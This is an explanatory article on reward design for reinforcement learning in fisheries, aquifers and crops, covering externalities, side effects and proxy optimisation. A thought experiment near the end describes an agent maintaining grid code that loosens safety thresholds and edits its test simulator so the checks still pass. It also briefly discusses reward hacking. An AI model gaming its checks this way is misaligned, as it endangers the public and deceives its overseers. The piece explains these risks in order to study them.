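# Reward design and environmental side effects in reinforcement learning for resource management

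## Rewards, renewable resources and costs that fall on others

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the largest total of a numerical reward. Researchers have tried it, mostly in simulation, on problems such as fishing quotas, dam releases and shared energy storage. The designer has to write the reward as a formula. For a fishery, it might be the value of the catch; for a farm's well, the value of the crop minus the cost of electricity. Anything the formula leaves out influences what the agent learns only if it affects something the formula includes. If pumping dries up a neighbour's well and the formula has no term for the neighbour, the agent will pump as much as it would if that well did not exist.

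Reward design for resource management means finding such omissions and correcting for them. It draws on the work of economists, who have studied costs imposed on outsiders for about a century, and of AI safety researchers, who study the unintended damage that automated systems do.

### The decision problem

Suppose a manager decides once a year how much water to pump from an aquifer. The state is the situation at the time of the decision, here the height of the water table. The action is the volume pumped, and the reward is the year's profit. Next year's water table depends on this year's, the volume pumped and the rain, so a model of the aquifer gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard definition of a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities, a reward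 function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything needed to predict the next state and reward, given the action. The model fails that condition if salt is entering the aquifer and the state records only the water level.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. "Pump 100 units when the water table is high and 40 when it is low" is a deterministic policy. A randomised policy might pump 40 or 60 units with equal probability when the water table is low.

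The agent's aim is the return, the discounted sum of rewards over time:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) points out that economists would call this discounted sum of rewards a present discounted value. The choice of the discount factor γ matters a good deal for resources that renew slowly. At γ = 0.95 per year, a profit of 100 counts as 60 if it is ten years away and less than 8 if it is fifty years away. A reward of 1 every year forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 20.

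An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state. If V(s) stands for that best return starting from state s, then V satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = the maximum over actions of [expected reward + γ × expected V(next state)]

A planner that knows the transition probabilities and the reward function can solve this equation directly by sweeping over all states and actions. A learning agent does not have the probabilities, so it learns from samples, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and adjusts its estimates after each one. It can use the samples to fit a model and then plan with that model, or it can learn the value of each action directly, as the widely used Q-learning method does.

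Learning without a model of the resource can greatly reduce reward. Rawat ran several decision makers for 500 periods on a simulated fishery and measured how much reward each lost relative to a planner given the true parameters. Two learners that fitted the growth equation and planned with it lost about 14 and 15 units, while Q-learning, which uses no model, lost about 275. The comparison favors the first two because Rawat gave them the right form of equation to fit. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (2021), Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues trained a neural-network agent to set fishing quotas without a model of the fish population. Its total reward over 100 simulated runs was indistinguishable from that of the known optimal policy. Its quotas differed most from the optimum at large stock sizes, which rarely occurred in the simulations.

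Reward design affects the planner and the learner in the same way, though, because both try to maximize the return defined by the designer's reward. If that reward omits a cost, the planner's answer doesn't account for it, and more data and better algorithms bring the learner closer to that answer.

### How a stock grows and collapses

A fish population or a forest replaces part of what people take from it. The usual starting model is logistic growth. If S is the stock, K the carrying capacity (the largest population the habitat supports) and r the growth rate when the population is small, then yearly growth is

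rS(1 − S/K)

Growth is slow when S is small, because few animals are breeding, and slow again near K, because they compete for food and space. It peaks at half of carrying capacity, where it equals rK/4. That peak is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest harvest that the stock can replace year after year. Rawat's fishery has r = 0.4 and K = 10, which gives these figures:

| Stock | Yearly growth (the catch that holds the stock there) |
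|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.84 |
| 9 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0 |

Suppose a regulator fixes a quota of 0.84 a year. The catch then equals growth at two stock levels, 3 and 7. A stock above 3 moves towards 7 and stays there. Below 3, growth falls short of the quota, so the stock shrinks, which reduces growth further until the population dies out. Raising the quota brings the two balance points closer together until they meet at 5, at a quota of 1. *myPhysmatics* (2025), a work on mathematical models, describes how extinction is certain above this critical quota, while at the quota itself the balance is unstable, so one bad breeding year can start the decline.

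Taking a fixed share of the stock is safer, because the catch falls as the stock falls. *A Logistic-Harvest Model with Allee Effect under Multiplicative Noise* (2020) derives that if the share is λ, the stock settles at K(1 − λ/r). The largest sustained catch comes from a share of r/2, which here means taking 20% a year from a stock of 5. At 30% the stock settles at 2.5 and the catch drops to 0.75, and at 40% the stock eventually falls to zero. The level at which the stock settles declines gradually as the share rises, but other populations have a threshold. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) contrasts the gradual decline to zero with a model in which the stock drops suddenly to a much lower level once harvesting passes a critical rate. An agent learning from catches would probably get little warning of such a drop.

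The logistic curve describes many aquifers poorly because groundwater does not reproduce and its recharge depends mostly on rain and geology. As with living resources, however, withdrawals that exceed replacement reduce the stock.

Rawat's experiment also included a decision maker that maximised each period's profit and ignored the stock. It took the maximum allowed catch of 1.5 units per period, 50% more than the fishery could replace. It earned more than the planner while the fish lasted, but the stock was gone within about fifteen periods. From then on, the decision maker earned roughly a sixth of the planner's profit per period. Its total loss was 753 units, compared with 447 for a cautious rule that took a fixed 0.5 units every period.

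Maximizing long-run return fixes that failure, since the lost fish are the agent's own future catch. How much this protects the stock depends on the discount factor γ. Leaving one more fish in the water this year yields 1 + g fish next year, where g = r(1 − 2S/K) is the extra growth per extra fish. Suppose the agent values only its catch, the price is constant, and fishing costs do not depend on the stock. The agent will then keep leaving fish until γ(1 + g) = 1. Ignoring random shocks, the stock is 4.3 when r = 0.4 and γ = 0.95, a little under the level that gives the greatest yield.

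In a slow-growing forest with r = 0.04, an extra tree left standing returns at most 1.04 trees next year. With a discount factor of 0.95, that return is worth less than one tree felled now, since 0.95 × 1.04 is less than 1. The return-maximising policy is therefore to fell the forest, even though the agent loses all later timber. The long-run return includes harm to the agent's own future yield, but discounts it. A discount factor of 0.95 is a common default in simulation studies.

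### Externalities and side effects

Raising the discount factor γ does not make an agent account for harm to others that its reward leaves out. Suppose a seabird colony feeds on the same fish and needs a stock of at least 7 to breed, but the reward counts only the catch. As γ approaches 1, the agent's preferred stock rises towards 5. No discount factor makes the agent keep the stock at 7, because moving from 5 to 7 would reduce the catch by 0.16 units a year and add nothing to the agent's reward.

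Economists call the birds' loss an externality, which is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the party whose reward the agent maximises. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) explains that a polluter counts only its private production costs, while the social cost also includes the neighbours' health bills and lost tourism, so the polluter produces more than is best for everyone together. Benefits can also fall on others. A farm that floods its fields in winter may refill the aquifer under its neighbours, and an agent rewarded only for the farm's profit will flood the fields too little.

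*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) models an externality within a Markov decision process (MDP). Each action gives one reward to the agent and a different reward to another party, and changes the state that both depend on. Unless the other party pays the agent to behave differently, the agent maximises only the sum of its own rewards.

AI safety researchers have studied a similar problem in engineering. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists avoiding negative side effects first among five research problems about accidents in machine learning. The paper says that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment." Its example is a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands on the quickest route, the robot will probably knock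 it over. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets, walls and many other things, and listing them all may not be feasible.

Indifference here means a weight of exactly zero, so even a tiny gain on the task can justify a large disruption. The agent in the fishery would give up the whole colony for 0.16 units of catch, or even for 0.001. Amodei and colleagues also distinguished side effects from reward hacking, in which the agent finds a loophole that scores well without doing the job. The fishing agent does its job well without using a loophole, so the loss of the colony is a side effect.

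"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that the designer usually wants something closer to "do the task, subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". It also argues that side effects are likely to be harmful on average, because people have often already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. This is the reasoning behind impact penalties, which penalize changes to the environment in general.

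A side effect is a change that the task did not call for and the reward does not count. Amodei and colleagues treated avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities, and noted that nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. The two ideas overlap, but some cases fit only one. Suppose an agent pumps groundwater and its reward covers only crops. If the pumping dries up a neighbour's well, that is both a side effect and an externality. If it cracks the foundations of the manager's own barn, that is a side effect but not an externality. If a city orders an agent to draw down a reservoir ahead of a flood, the boat owners who lose their season suffer an externality, but the low water is not a side effect because the task called for it.

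Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) observed in *Be Considerate* that some methods for avoiding side effects measure only how an action changes the agent's own future abilities. Under these methods, an agent running a pump could dry out a wetland downstream, and the damage would not count as long as the agent's own options stayed open. They proposed measuring the effect on the wellbeing of others instead, including passive processes such as climate and waterways.

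Both framings suggest that the omission is an oversight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) objects that those who control a system sometimes choose its objective knowing that it works against people with less influence. An irrigation district that commissions a pumping agent may understand what happens downstream. In such a case, finding the missing cost is easier than getting it included in the objective, which requires someone with authority over the district to insist on it.

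### Counting more than one thing

A designer has to record the omitted cost before reasoning about it. The simplest way is to use a reward vector, a list of numbers that the environment returns at each step, with one number per objective, such as catch and breeding birds. Rawat describes an industrial case, Facebook's Horizon platform, which stores a vector of business metrics for each decision and combines them into a single reward only at training time, using weights that the user supplies. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated an energy reserve shared by several users. Even in their final results, they reported emergency grid power, deep-discharge stress and lost storage capacity separately, arguing that adding them up would impose arbitrary weights and could hide trade-offs.

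When the reward is a vector, one policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. In the fishery table, suppose the objectives are the steady yearly catch and the number of birds, and that a larger stock supports more birds. Holding the stock at 7 dominates holding it at 3, since the catch is the same 0.84 and the birds do better. Neither 5 nor 7 dominates the other, because a stock of 5 gives a larger catch but leaves fewer fish for the birds. The undominated outcomes, here every stock from 5 to 10, make up the Pareto front. Choosing among them requires a judgement about how much the birds matter, which the agent can't get from more learning.

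Many harms come from being in a bad state for a long time, so designers also need a measure of time that fits with discounting. The discounted time that a policy spends in state s is the sum, over all years t = 0, 1, 2, …, of γᵗ times the probability of being in s in year t. Over all states, these sums add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 discounted years at γ = 0.95. Dividing a state's discounted time by this total gives its share. Suppose a pumping policy keeps the water table high for ten years and low from then on. The low state's share of discounted time is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

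Any return can be calculated from these quantities by multiplying the discounted time in each state by the reward there and adding the results. If the reward also depends on the action, the calculation uses state-action pairs. The same quantities work for profit, wetland damage and anything else in the vector. Because they are discounted, they give less weight to later outcomes. If a policy permanently ruins the aquifer after fifty years, the ruined state accounts for less than 8% of the discounted time.

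Once designers have quantified the damage, they can account for it in three main ways. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a version of each. Designers can convert the damage into a penalty and subtract it from the reward, much as the economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments tax polluters by the amount of harm they do. They can set a limit, so that the agent maximises profit only among policies that keep the damage below a fixed level. Or they can keep the objectives separate and choose among the trade-offs, for instance by deciding how much profit to give up and then finding the policy that does the least damage within that allowance.

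## How a cost missing from the reward leads to overuse

### The aquifer example

A farm draws on an aquifer whose water table is either High or Low at the start of each year. An agent decides how hard to pump. Its reward is the farm's profit for the year, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

| Water table | Action | Profit | Water table next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Pump lightly | 6 | High |
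| High | Pump heavily | 10 | Low |
| Low | Pump heavily | 7 | Low |
| Low | Rest the pumps | 0 | High |

A wetland downstream depends on the same aquifer. Each year that starts Low does damage to the wetland valued at 3, in the same units as the profit, and the reward leaves that damage out.

Nothing in this model is random, so each policy's return can be calculated directly. Suppose the water table starts High. Pumping lightly every year earns 6 a year, for a return of 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60. Pumping heavily every year earns 10 in the first year and 7 in every later year, for a return of 10 + 0.9 × 70 = 73. Alternating, by pumping heavily when the table is High and resting when it is Low, returns only about 53.

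We can check with the Bellman equation that always pumping heavily is optimal. Under that policy, a High aquifer has a value of 73 and a Low one 70. Pumping lightly for one year in the High state would give 6 + 0.9 × 73 = 71.7, which is less than 73. Resting for one year in the Low state would give 0.9 × 73 = 65.7, which is less than 70. So the agent depletes the aquifer in the first year and never lets it recover.

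Heavy pumping leaves the aquifer Low from the second year on, which is 9 of the 10 discounted years. The wetland therefore loses 27, and counting that damage lowers the return from heavy pumping from 73 to 46. Light pumping does no damage, so its return stays at 60. The farm's gain from depleting the aquifer is 13, about half of what the wetland loses.

### Omission and impatience

A more patient agent would also pump heavily, taking 10 in the first year and 7 in each later year. For any discount factor γ below 1, always pumping heavily returns 10 + 7γ/(1 − γ) and always pumping lightly returns 6/(1 − γ). Multiplying both by 1 − γ gives 10 − 3γ and 6, and 10 − 3γ is always above 7. Even the depleted aquifer earns the farm 7 a year, compared with 6 from conserving it, so giving more weight to future years doesn't change the choice.

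Suppose lifting water from a Low table costs so much that heavy pumping there earns 4 instead of 7. The comparison becomes 10 − 6γ against 6, so depletion gives the higher return only if γ is below 2/3.

| Discount factor | Always light | Always heavy, Low pays 7 | Always heavy, Low pays 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 17 | 14 |
| 2/3 | 18 | 24 | 18 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 73 | 46 |
| 0.99 | 600 | 703 | 406 |

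At γ = 0.9 the agent with the changed number conserves the aquifer, although its reward still has no term for the wetland. The wetland survives because the farm happens to need the same high water table. That protection depends on the price of electricity and the depth of the well. If the reward for heavy pumping in the Low state were 5, the agent would deplete the aquifer at any discount factor below 0.8, and if it were 6 or more, at every discount factor.

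A designer who sees an agent deplete a simulated stock can therefore raise the discount factor and solve the problem again. If the depletion stops, the discount factor was too low. If it continues, conserving the stock does not increase the agent's return, and any reason to conserve has to come from costs that the reward omits. A low discount factor and a missing cost can also occur together. In the original version with γ = 0.5, always pumping heavily returns 14 even after subtracting the wetland's losses, while light pumping returns 12, so adding the missing cost to the reward would not stop the heavy pumping.

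### Why neglected attributes fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) studied the general problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a state of the world s is a list of L attributes. People want more of each attribute, and their true utility U depends on all of them. The constraint C(s) ≤ 0 represents limited resources. C increases with every attribute, so once the limit is reached, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The designer gives the agent a proxy objective that depends on only some of the attributes, and the agent changes the state until the proxy is as high as possible.

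Their first theorem is that if this process settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor there. Suppose the proxy counts crops but not the wetland, and the wetland is still above its floor. Because C rises with every attribute, the agent can lower the wetland slightly to free some of the resource and use it for crops. This raises the proxy, so the process has not yet settled.

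Reaching the floor is not always bad overall. If the wetland in the aquifer example lost only 1 a year, depletion would return 73 − 9 = 64 with the damage counted, still more than 60, and the omission would have done no harm. The second theorem therefore gives conditions under which true utility ends up below any given level. The floor of some missing attribute must be low enough, and for every level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or has utility below u.

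The compactness condition is typically met when people get less from each further unit of an attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. The condition is met if every sensitivity shrinks towards zero as its attribute grows and some technical conditions hold.

*Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives a small example with two goods, x and y, which could represent crops and a wetland. True utility is x + y, subject to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither x nor y can fall below 0. Utility is highest when x and y are each about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An agent rewarded only for x ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. If it started with x and y both at 3, it has reduced total utility from 6 to about 4.25.

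Lowering the floor makes this much worse. If y could fall to −10, the agent would push it there, giving up ten units of wetland to raise crops, x, by only 0.07 units, from 4.25 to 4.32. The total would be about −5.7.

The harm can also be delayed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated a content recommender with four attributes and a proxy covering two of them. True utility rose at first, so a short trial would have shown an improvement, but it then levelled off and fell. It eventually fell below its starting value whichever two attributes the proxy included.

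An agent can neglect an attribute without ignoring it completely. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an agent that has a fixed budget of effort and follows partly its evaluation and partly the designer's real objective. The model builds on a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure.

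Suppose an agent divides 100 hours between maintaining pumps and repairing leaks, and the value of each job is the square root of the hours spent on it. The evaluation measures only the pumps. If the agent gives equal weight to the evaluation and the real objective, pumps get a weight of 1 and leaks 0.5, so it spends 80 hours on pumps and 20 on leaks. The total value is then about 5% lower than with the best split, 50 hours on each. An agent that followed only the evaluation would spend all 100 hours on pumps, and the total value would be 29% lower.

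### Where the argument fails

Neth objects that the compactness condition is too weak, because it doesn't guarantee any loss from a given starting point. In the example with x and y, an agent that starts from 2 and 2 raises the total from 4 to 4.25, because the floor stops it from taking more. Neth also objects that the condition is too strong, because it rules out every utility function with a lower limit. There is presumably a limit to how bad a dried-out valley can get, yet optimising crops alone can still make the valley worse. The theorem also describes only where the process ends, not how many years it takes to get there.

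In the aquifer example, when heavy pumping in the Low state gives a reward of 4, a patient agent leaves the wetland in perfect condition even though the reward omits it. The first theorem does not apply because it assumes that lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources for the rewarded ones, whereas here a lower water table hurts both the farm and the wetland. The theorem fits best where omitted and rewarded attributes compete, as when a river can fill either an irrigation canal or a marsh.

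Including every attribute in the reward does not guarantee a good result either. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that rise with everything people value but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. An agent optimizing such a proxy ends up on the Pareto front, but they prove that for every point on the front, including the one people like least, some such proxy leads to it. In their example, a restaurant agent whose proxy includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction gives up satisfaction entirely. In the fishery with seabirds, wrong rates could lead to anything from a stock near 5, too low for the birds to breed, to a stock of 10 with no fishing. The theorem shows that such proxies exist, but not how likely a designer or a training process is to produce one.

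### Holding things constant and revising the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some remedies work in their model. One is to stop the agent from changing any attribute that the proxy leaves out. If the proxy correctly values the attributes it includes, given the current state of the others, every gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility. In the aquifer example, an agent that had to leave the wetland unchanged would pump lightly. This remedy is difficult to apply because the agent must hold constant many things that nobody has listed, a problem that impact penalties try to solve.

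The other remedy is to let people revise the proxy at regular intervals. This doesn't help if the agent may behave in the worst possible way between reviews, because it could destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, and the safest course is then to switch it off at once. The remedy therefore assumes an efficient agent, one that lowers an attribute missing from the proxy only to use the resource this frees. At each review, the designer writes a proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those that currently matter most per unit of resource. True utility then rises as long as the state doesn't move far before the next review.

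Combining the two remedies works better still. The proxy includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, and everything else stays fixed. Repeated reviews then shift resources from their least valuable use to their most valuable one until all uses have the same marginal value, which is the best state people could have reached.

The speed condition is hard to meet in the aquifer example, where one year of heavy pumping lowers the water table from High to Low. Suppose a regulator reviews the policy after that year, orders a year's rest and then requires light pumping. With the damage counted, the return is 10 − 2.7 + 48.6 = 55.9, 4.1 less than light pumping throughout would give. Without the review, the loss is 14. Most of this reduction in loss depends on the water table recovering in one year. If it never recovered, the review would come too late to save the wetland.

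### Highly capable agents

In the aquifer example, the designer could correct the reward by adding one term. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, 2026) ask how much a designer would have to specify when an agent can do far more than choose between two pumping rates. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes, regardless of how the agent brought them about. A reward based on profit and water levels is consequentialist.

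Their baseline is a policy chosen with no knowledge of either the environment or the designer's preferences. Such a policy is useless but mostly harmless, because doing serious damage takes skill. An agent that skilfully maximises an unrelated reward does much worse. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the two. To stay above that threshold, a fixed reward must carry at least this many bits of information about what the designer wants:

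(1 / attainability) × D

Attainability is the highest chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the result of optimising an unrelated reward. If the threshold is 0.5 and that result is about 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If no outcome is attainable more than one time in a million, the reward then needs at least 2.3 million bits. The reward must also rank the alternatives to any one good outcome correctly, because that outcome will probably be out of reach. For an agent that runs a company's software, by one estimate, the requirement could reach millions or billions of terabytes.

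One plausible thought experiment involves an agent that maintains the code of an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of power cuts and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce the number of cuts and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. This puts the grid at risk of a much larger blackout. The designer could rule out this trick once someone had noticed it, but the example is meant to show that there are too many such tricks to list in advance.

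The bound rests on a strong assumption, which the paper acknowledges, that knowing how good one outcome is gives no information about any other. Water levels of 20 and 21 metres are almost equally good, so a designer of a real reward who knows the value of one can estimate the value of the other. The paper also analyses groups of outcomes with equal value, and argues that the information requirement can stay just as large if the outcomes in a group are all attainable or all unattainable together. The bound matters much less for a narrow resource task. The agent in the aquifer example can reach either water level with certainty, so attainability is 1 and the bound shrinks to a few bits. The bound matters more for an agent that can rewrite software, change sensors or negotiate contracts.

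Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent can help. They penalize the agent for departing from the baseline policy, and a parameter sets how strongly it pursues the proxy despite that penalty. Even if the reward carries very little information, some proxy and some strength of pursuit will beat the baseline, provided that some of the equally good baseline policies turn out better than others. They call this Goldilocks' Law. For a water agency, it would mean letting an agent adjust existing release rules by small amounts instead of inventing new ones. The proof shows that a suitable setting exists, but not how to find it.

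### A fishery with a single owner

An agent that bears the cost of depletion itself does not usually overuse the resource. The fishery of Lapeyrolerie and colleagues has one manager, whose reward is the discounted catch, so every fish left in the water can add to the manager's later rewards. The optimal policy is constant escapement, in which the manager catches nothing while the stock is below a target of 0.5 and exactly the surplus when it is above.

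They trained an agent with TD3, a widely used algorithm for problems in which actions are quantities rather than choices from a list. The trained agent also stopped fishing below 0.5, and above that level it left slightly more fish than the optimal policy would. The reward didn't favour leaving the extra fish, so this was probably due to imperfect learning, and it barely reduced the catch. When the researchers gave the agent the stock estimates for Argentine hake from 1986 to 2014, when the stock declined markedly, it set quotas well below the historical catches and eventually closed the fishery, although nobody can know whether those quotas would have saved the stock.

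The result depends on the stock having one owner. If several fleets fished the same stock, one fleet could catch the fish that another spared. The result also covers only the species in the catch. *Pretty darn good control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) simulates two competing prey species and a predator that eats both over 200 years. In the harder versions, fleets catch the two prey species. A reward that counted only the catch would give an agent little reason to protect the predator, and possibly a reason to let it starve, since it eats fish that the fleets could sell.

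The researchers therefore added a penalty. If any of the three populations fell to 0.05, compared with a natural range of 0.5 to 1, the run ended and the agent lost 100/t, where t was the year of the collapse. In the hardest version, where one prey species also reproduced more slowly over time, the trained agent rarely caused a collapse and earned more than either of two standard fishing rules. One of those rules removes a fixed share of each stock every year, and the shares that maximised its average reward still led to a collapse in a large fraction of runs because the extra catch outweighed the penalty.

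The formula also penalizes some harm too lightly or not at all. The penalty is 10 units for a collapse in year 10 but only 1 for a collapse in year 100, apart from the catch lost when the run ends. There is no penalty for a population at 0.06, roughly a tenth of its natural level.

### Listing what a reward omits

A designer can look for omissions by taking each action in turn, writing down everything it changes, and asking who bears each effect, whether the effect comes back into the reward, and whether it is reversible. For the pumping agent, the list might begin like this:

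| Effect of heavy pumping | Who bears it | Comes back into profit? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water costs more to lift | The farm | Yes, from the next year | Yes, by resting |
| The wetland dries out | People and wildlife downstream | No | In the example, within a year; in reality perhaps not |
| Neighbours' wells run dry | Other farms | Only if they sue or respond | Often, if pumping falls |
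| The ground sinks as clay layers compact | Owners of buildings and canals above | Partly | Mostly not |

Asking who bears each effect identifies people whom the farm's accounts leave out. It also helps to ask about combinations of actions, because two pumps that are harmless separately may together dry out a spring. Wang and Huang point out that the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of tools an agent controls. For example, ten pumps form 45 pairs.

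Some costs depend on the timing of catches rather than their total. *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2024) optimised fishing rules for walleye, a freshwater fish, in Alberta under different rewards. One counted total catch, and another raised each year's catch to the power 0.6, which favours steady harvests. A catch of 10 every year has the same total as a catch that alternates between 0 and 20, but the alternating catch is worth about a quarter less under the second reward. A reward based on total catch omits any harm to crews or anglers in the empty years.

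The designer can test whether an effect influences the reward by changing the effect's size in the simulator and solving the problem again. In the aquifer example, doubling the wetland's losses leaves the agent's return at 73 and its policy unchanged, so these losses do not affect the reward. Cutting the profit from a Low aquifer from 7 to 4 changes both the return and the policy. If an effect does influence the reward, the designer still has to check when, because discounting shrinks late losses.

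The reward also affects what the agent needs to measure. In the walleye study, a third reward counted only large, old fish. Measuring the average weight of the fish in addition to their total mass improved the fishing rules under that reward but not under the other two. A designer who adds an omitted cost should therefore check that the agent can observe what the cost depends on.

Even reversible damage may take a larger change to undo than it took to cause. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues also modelled an ecosystem under slowly worsening conditions, such as rising temperature. Conditions start at 0.19 on an arbitrary scale, and the ecosystem collapses when they reach about 0.215. It recovers only when they fall back to 0.165, so undoing the collapse takes twice the change that caused it. Their agent's reward included the value of the healthy ecosystem, and the agent usually acted early enough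 to prevent a collapse or strongly enough to reverse one. In 3 of 100 runs, the ecosystem degraded so far that the agent stopped intervening, because restoring it would have taken more effort than the recovery was worth.

An effect that is easy to reverse can also last forever if reversing it lowers the agent's return. One year of rest would restore the aquifer, but resting it would lower the agent's return from 70 to 65.7, so the agent never does. The designer should therefore record what would have to be given up to undo each effect, and whether anyone whose reward counts would be better off undoing it.

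## Putting a price on the damage inside a single reward

The simplest remedy for an omitted cost is to subtract it from the reward:

reward = profit − price × damage

A simulator or sensor provides the amount of damage at each step, such as the kilograms of nitrate washed out of the soil. The price converts this amount into the same units as the profit. Combining several objectives into one number in this way is called scalarisation. The agent still maximises a single return, so the designer can use any standard algorithm, but has to choose the price, the units and when to deduct the damage from the reward.

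### How the aquifer policy changes with the price

Suppose the designer of the pumping agent subtracts a penalty d from the reward in every year that starts with a Low water table. The actual damage to the wetland in such a year is 3, but the designer may not know this.

If the water table starts High, pumping heavily earns 4 more than pumping lightly in the first year. In each later year it earns 7 − d instead of 6, a difference of 1 − d. At γ = 0.9 the later years count as 9 discounted years, so the total gain from depleting the aquifer is

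4 + 9(1 − d) = 13 − 9d

This is negative if d is above 13/9, or about 1.44. The agent then pumps lightly and preserves the aquifer.

If the water table starts Low, the agent pays d for the first year whether it pumps or rests. Resting costs it 7 in lost profit that year. In each later year it earns 6 instead of 7 − d, so the total gain from restoring the aquifer is

−7 + 9(d − 1) = 9d − 16

This is positive only if d is above 16/9, or about 1.78.

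| Charge d | From High: deplete | From High: preserve | From Low: keep pumping | From Low: restore and preserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 | 60 | 70 | 54 |
| 1.4 | 60.4 | 60 | 56 | 52.6 |
| 1.6 | 58.6 | 60 | 54 | 52.4 |
| 2 | 55 | 60 | 50 | 52 |
| 3 | 46 | 60 | 40 | 51 |

At a charge of 1.6, an agent that starts with a full aquifer preserves it, but an agent with the same reward that starts with a depleted one leaves it depleted. The later benefit of a High water table is the same for both, but the first agent gives up 4 to get it and the second gives up 7. A designer who tests the reward only on a full aquifer would miss this difference, and many real aquifers and fisheries are already depleted when a new manager takes over.

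A charge that is slightly too low does not protect the wetland. At 1.4, the agent's return drops from 73 to 60.4, but it pumps as it did before. Raising the charge to 1.45 saves a full aquifer. Above 1.78, a higher charge does not change the policy, so a designer who estimated the wetland's loss at 2 or at 10 would get the same policy as one who knew the true figure. The policy changes abruptly because the agent has only two choices in each state. With more pumping rates available, it would usually change in smaller steps.

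The thresholds also depend on the discount factor γ. In general they are 1 + 4(1 − γ)/γ and 1 + 7(1 − γ)/γ. At γ = 0.99 they fall to about 1.04 and 1.07, while at γ = 0.5 they rise to 5 and 8, well above the wetland's true loss of 3. A designer who changes the discount factor should check the penalty again.

### Choosing the units and the moment of charging

If the damage has a known cost in money, that cost is the natural penalty. Otherwise, the designer can set a limit on the damage and let the algorithm find a multiplier that enforces it. Either way, the size of the penalty is meaningful only relative to the other terms in the reward, so it helps to express them all in one unit that people understand. *To Measure or Not* (2025), a study of wheat fertilisation, sets one unit of reward equal to one kilogram of wheat.

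*CropGym* (Overweg, Berghuijs and Athanasiadis, 2021) had used kilograms in the same way. Its simulated agent decides each week how much nitrogen to put on winter wheat in the Netherlands, in steps of 20 kg per hectare. The reward is the extra grain compared with an unfertilised field, minus β times the fertiliser applied. A kilogram of wheat and a kilogram of fertiliser cost about the same, so β = 1 roughly matches the farmer's costs and anything higher adds a penalty for environmental harm. With β = 10, the agent earned more reward than standard practice in three of four test years, but its yield was somewhat lower in two of the four. The penalty is based on fertiliser applied rather than pollution, so a kilogram that the crop absorbs reduces the reward as much as one that reaches a river.

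In the aquifer example, the agent receives the penalty for a Low water table a year after the pumping that caused it. If it received the penalty when it pumped heavily, the thresholds would drop by a tenth, to 1.3 and 1.6. A one-time penalty for letting the water table fall would have to exceed 13 to protect a full aquifer. No such penalty would restore a depleted one, because an agent that starts in the Low state never has to incur it.

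Long delays matter more. If the wetland's loss of 3 became visible only ten years after each Low year and the agent were penalized then, discounting would shrink the penalty to about 1.05, and the agent would deplete the aquifer. The designer can avoid this by applying the full penalty when the agent does the damage. Whether that is right depends on whether the people downstream discount losses ten years away as heavily as the agent does.

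### Five rewards for one maize field

Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, tested how the weights in a reward affect the way an agent manages a field. They used Gym-DSSAT, which connects a learning agent to DSSAT, a widely used crop simulator. Each day the agent chose how much nitrogen to apply (0 to 160 kg per hectare, in steps of 40) and how much to irrigate (0 to 24 litres per square metre, in steps of 6). It observed 28 variables, including nitrate leaching, in which water carries nitrogen below the roots. Leached nitrate pollutes rivers and lakes.

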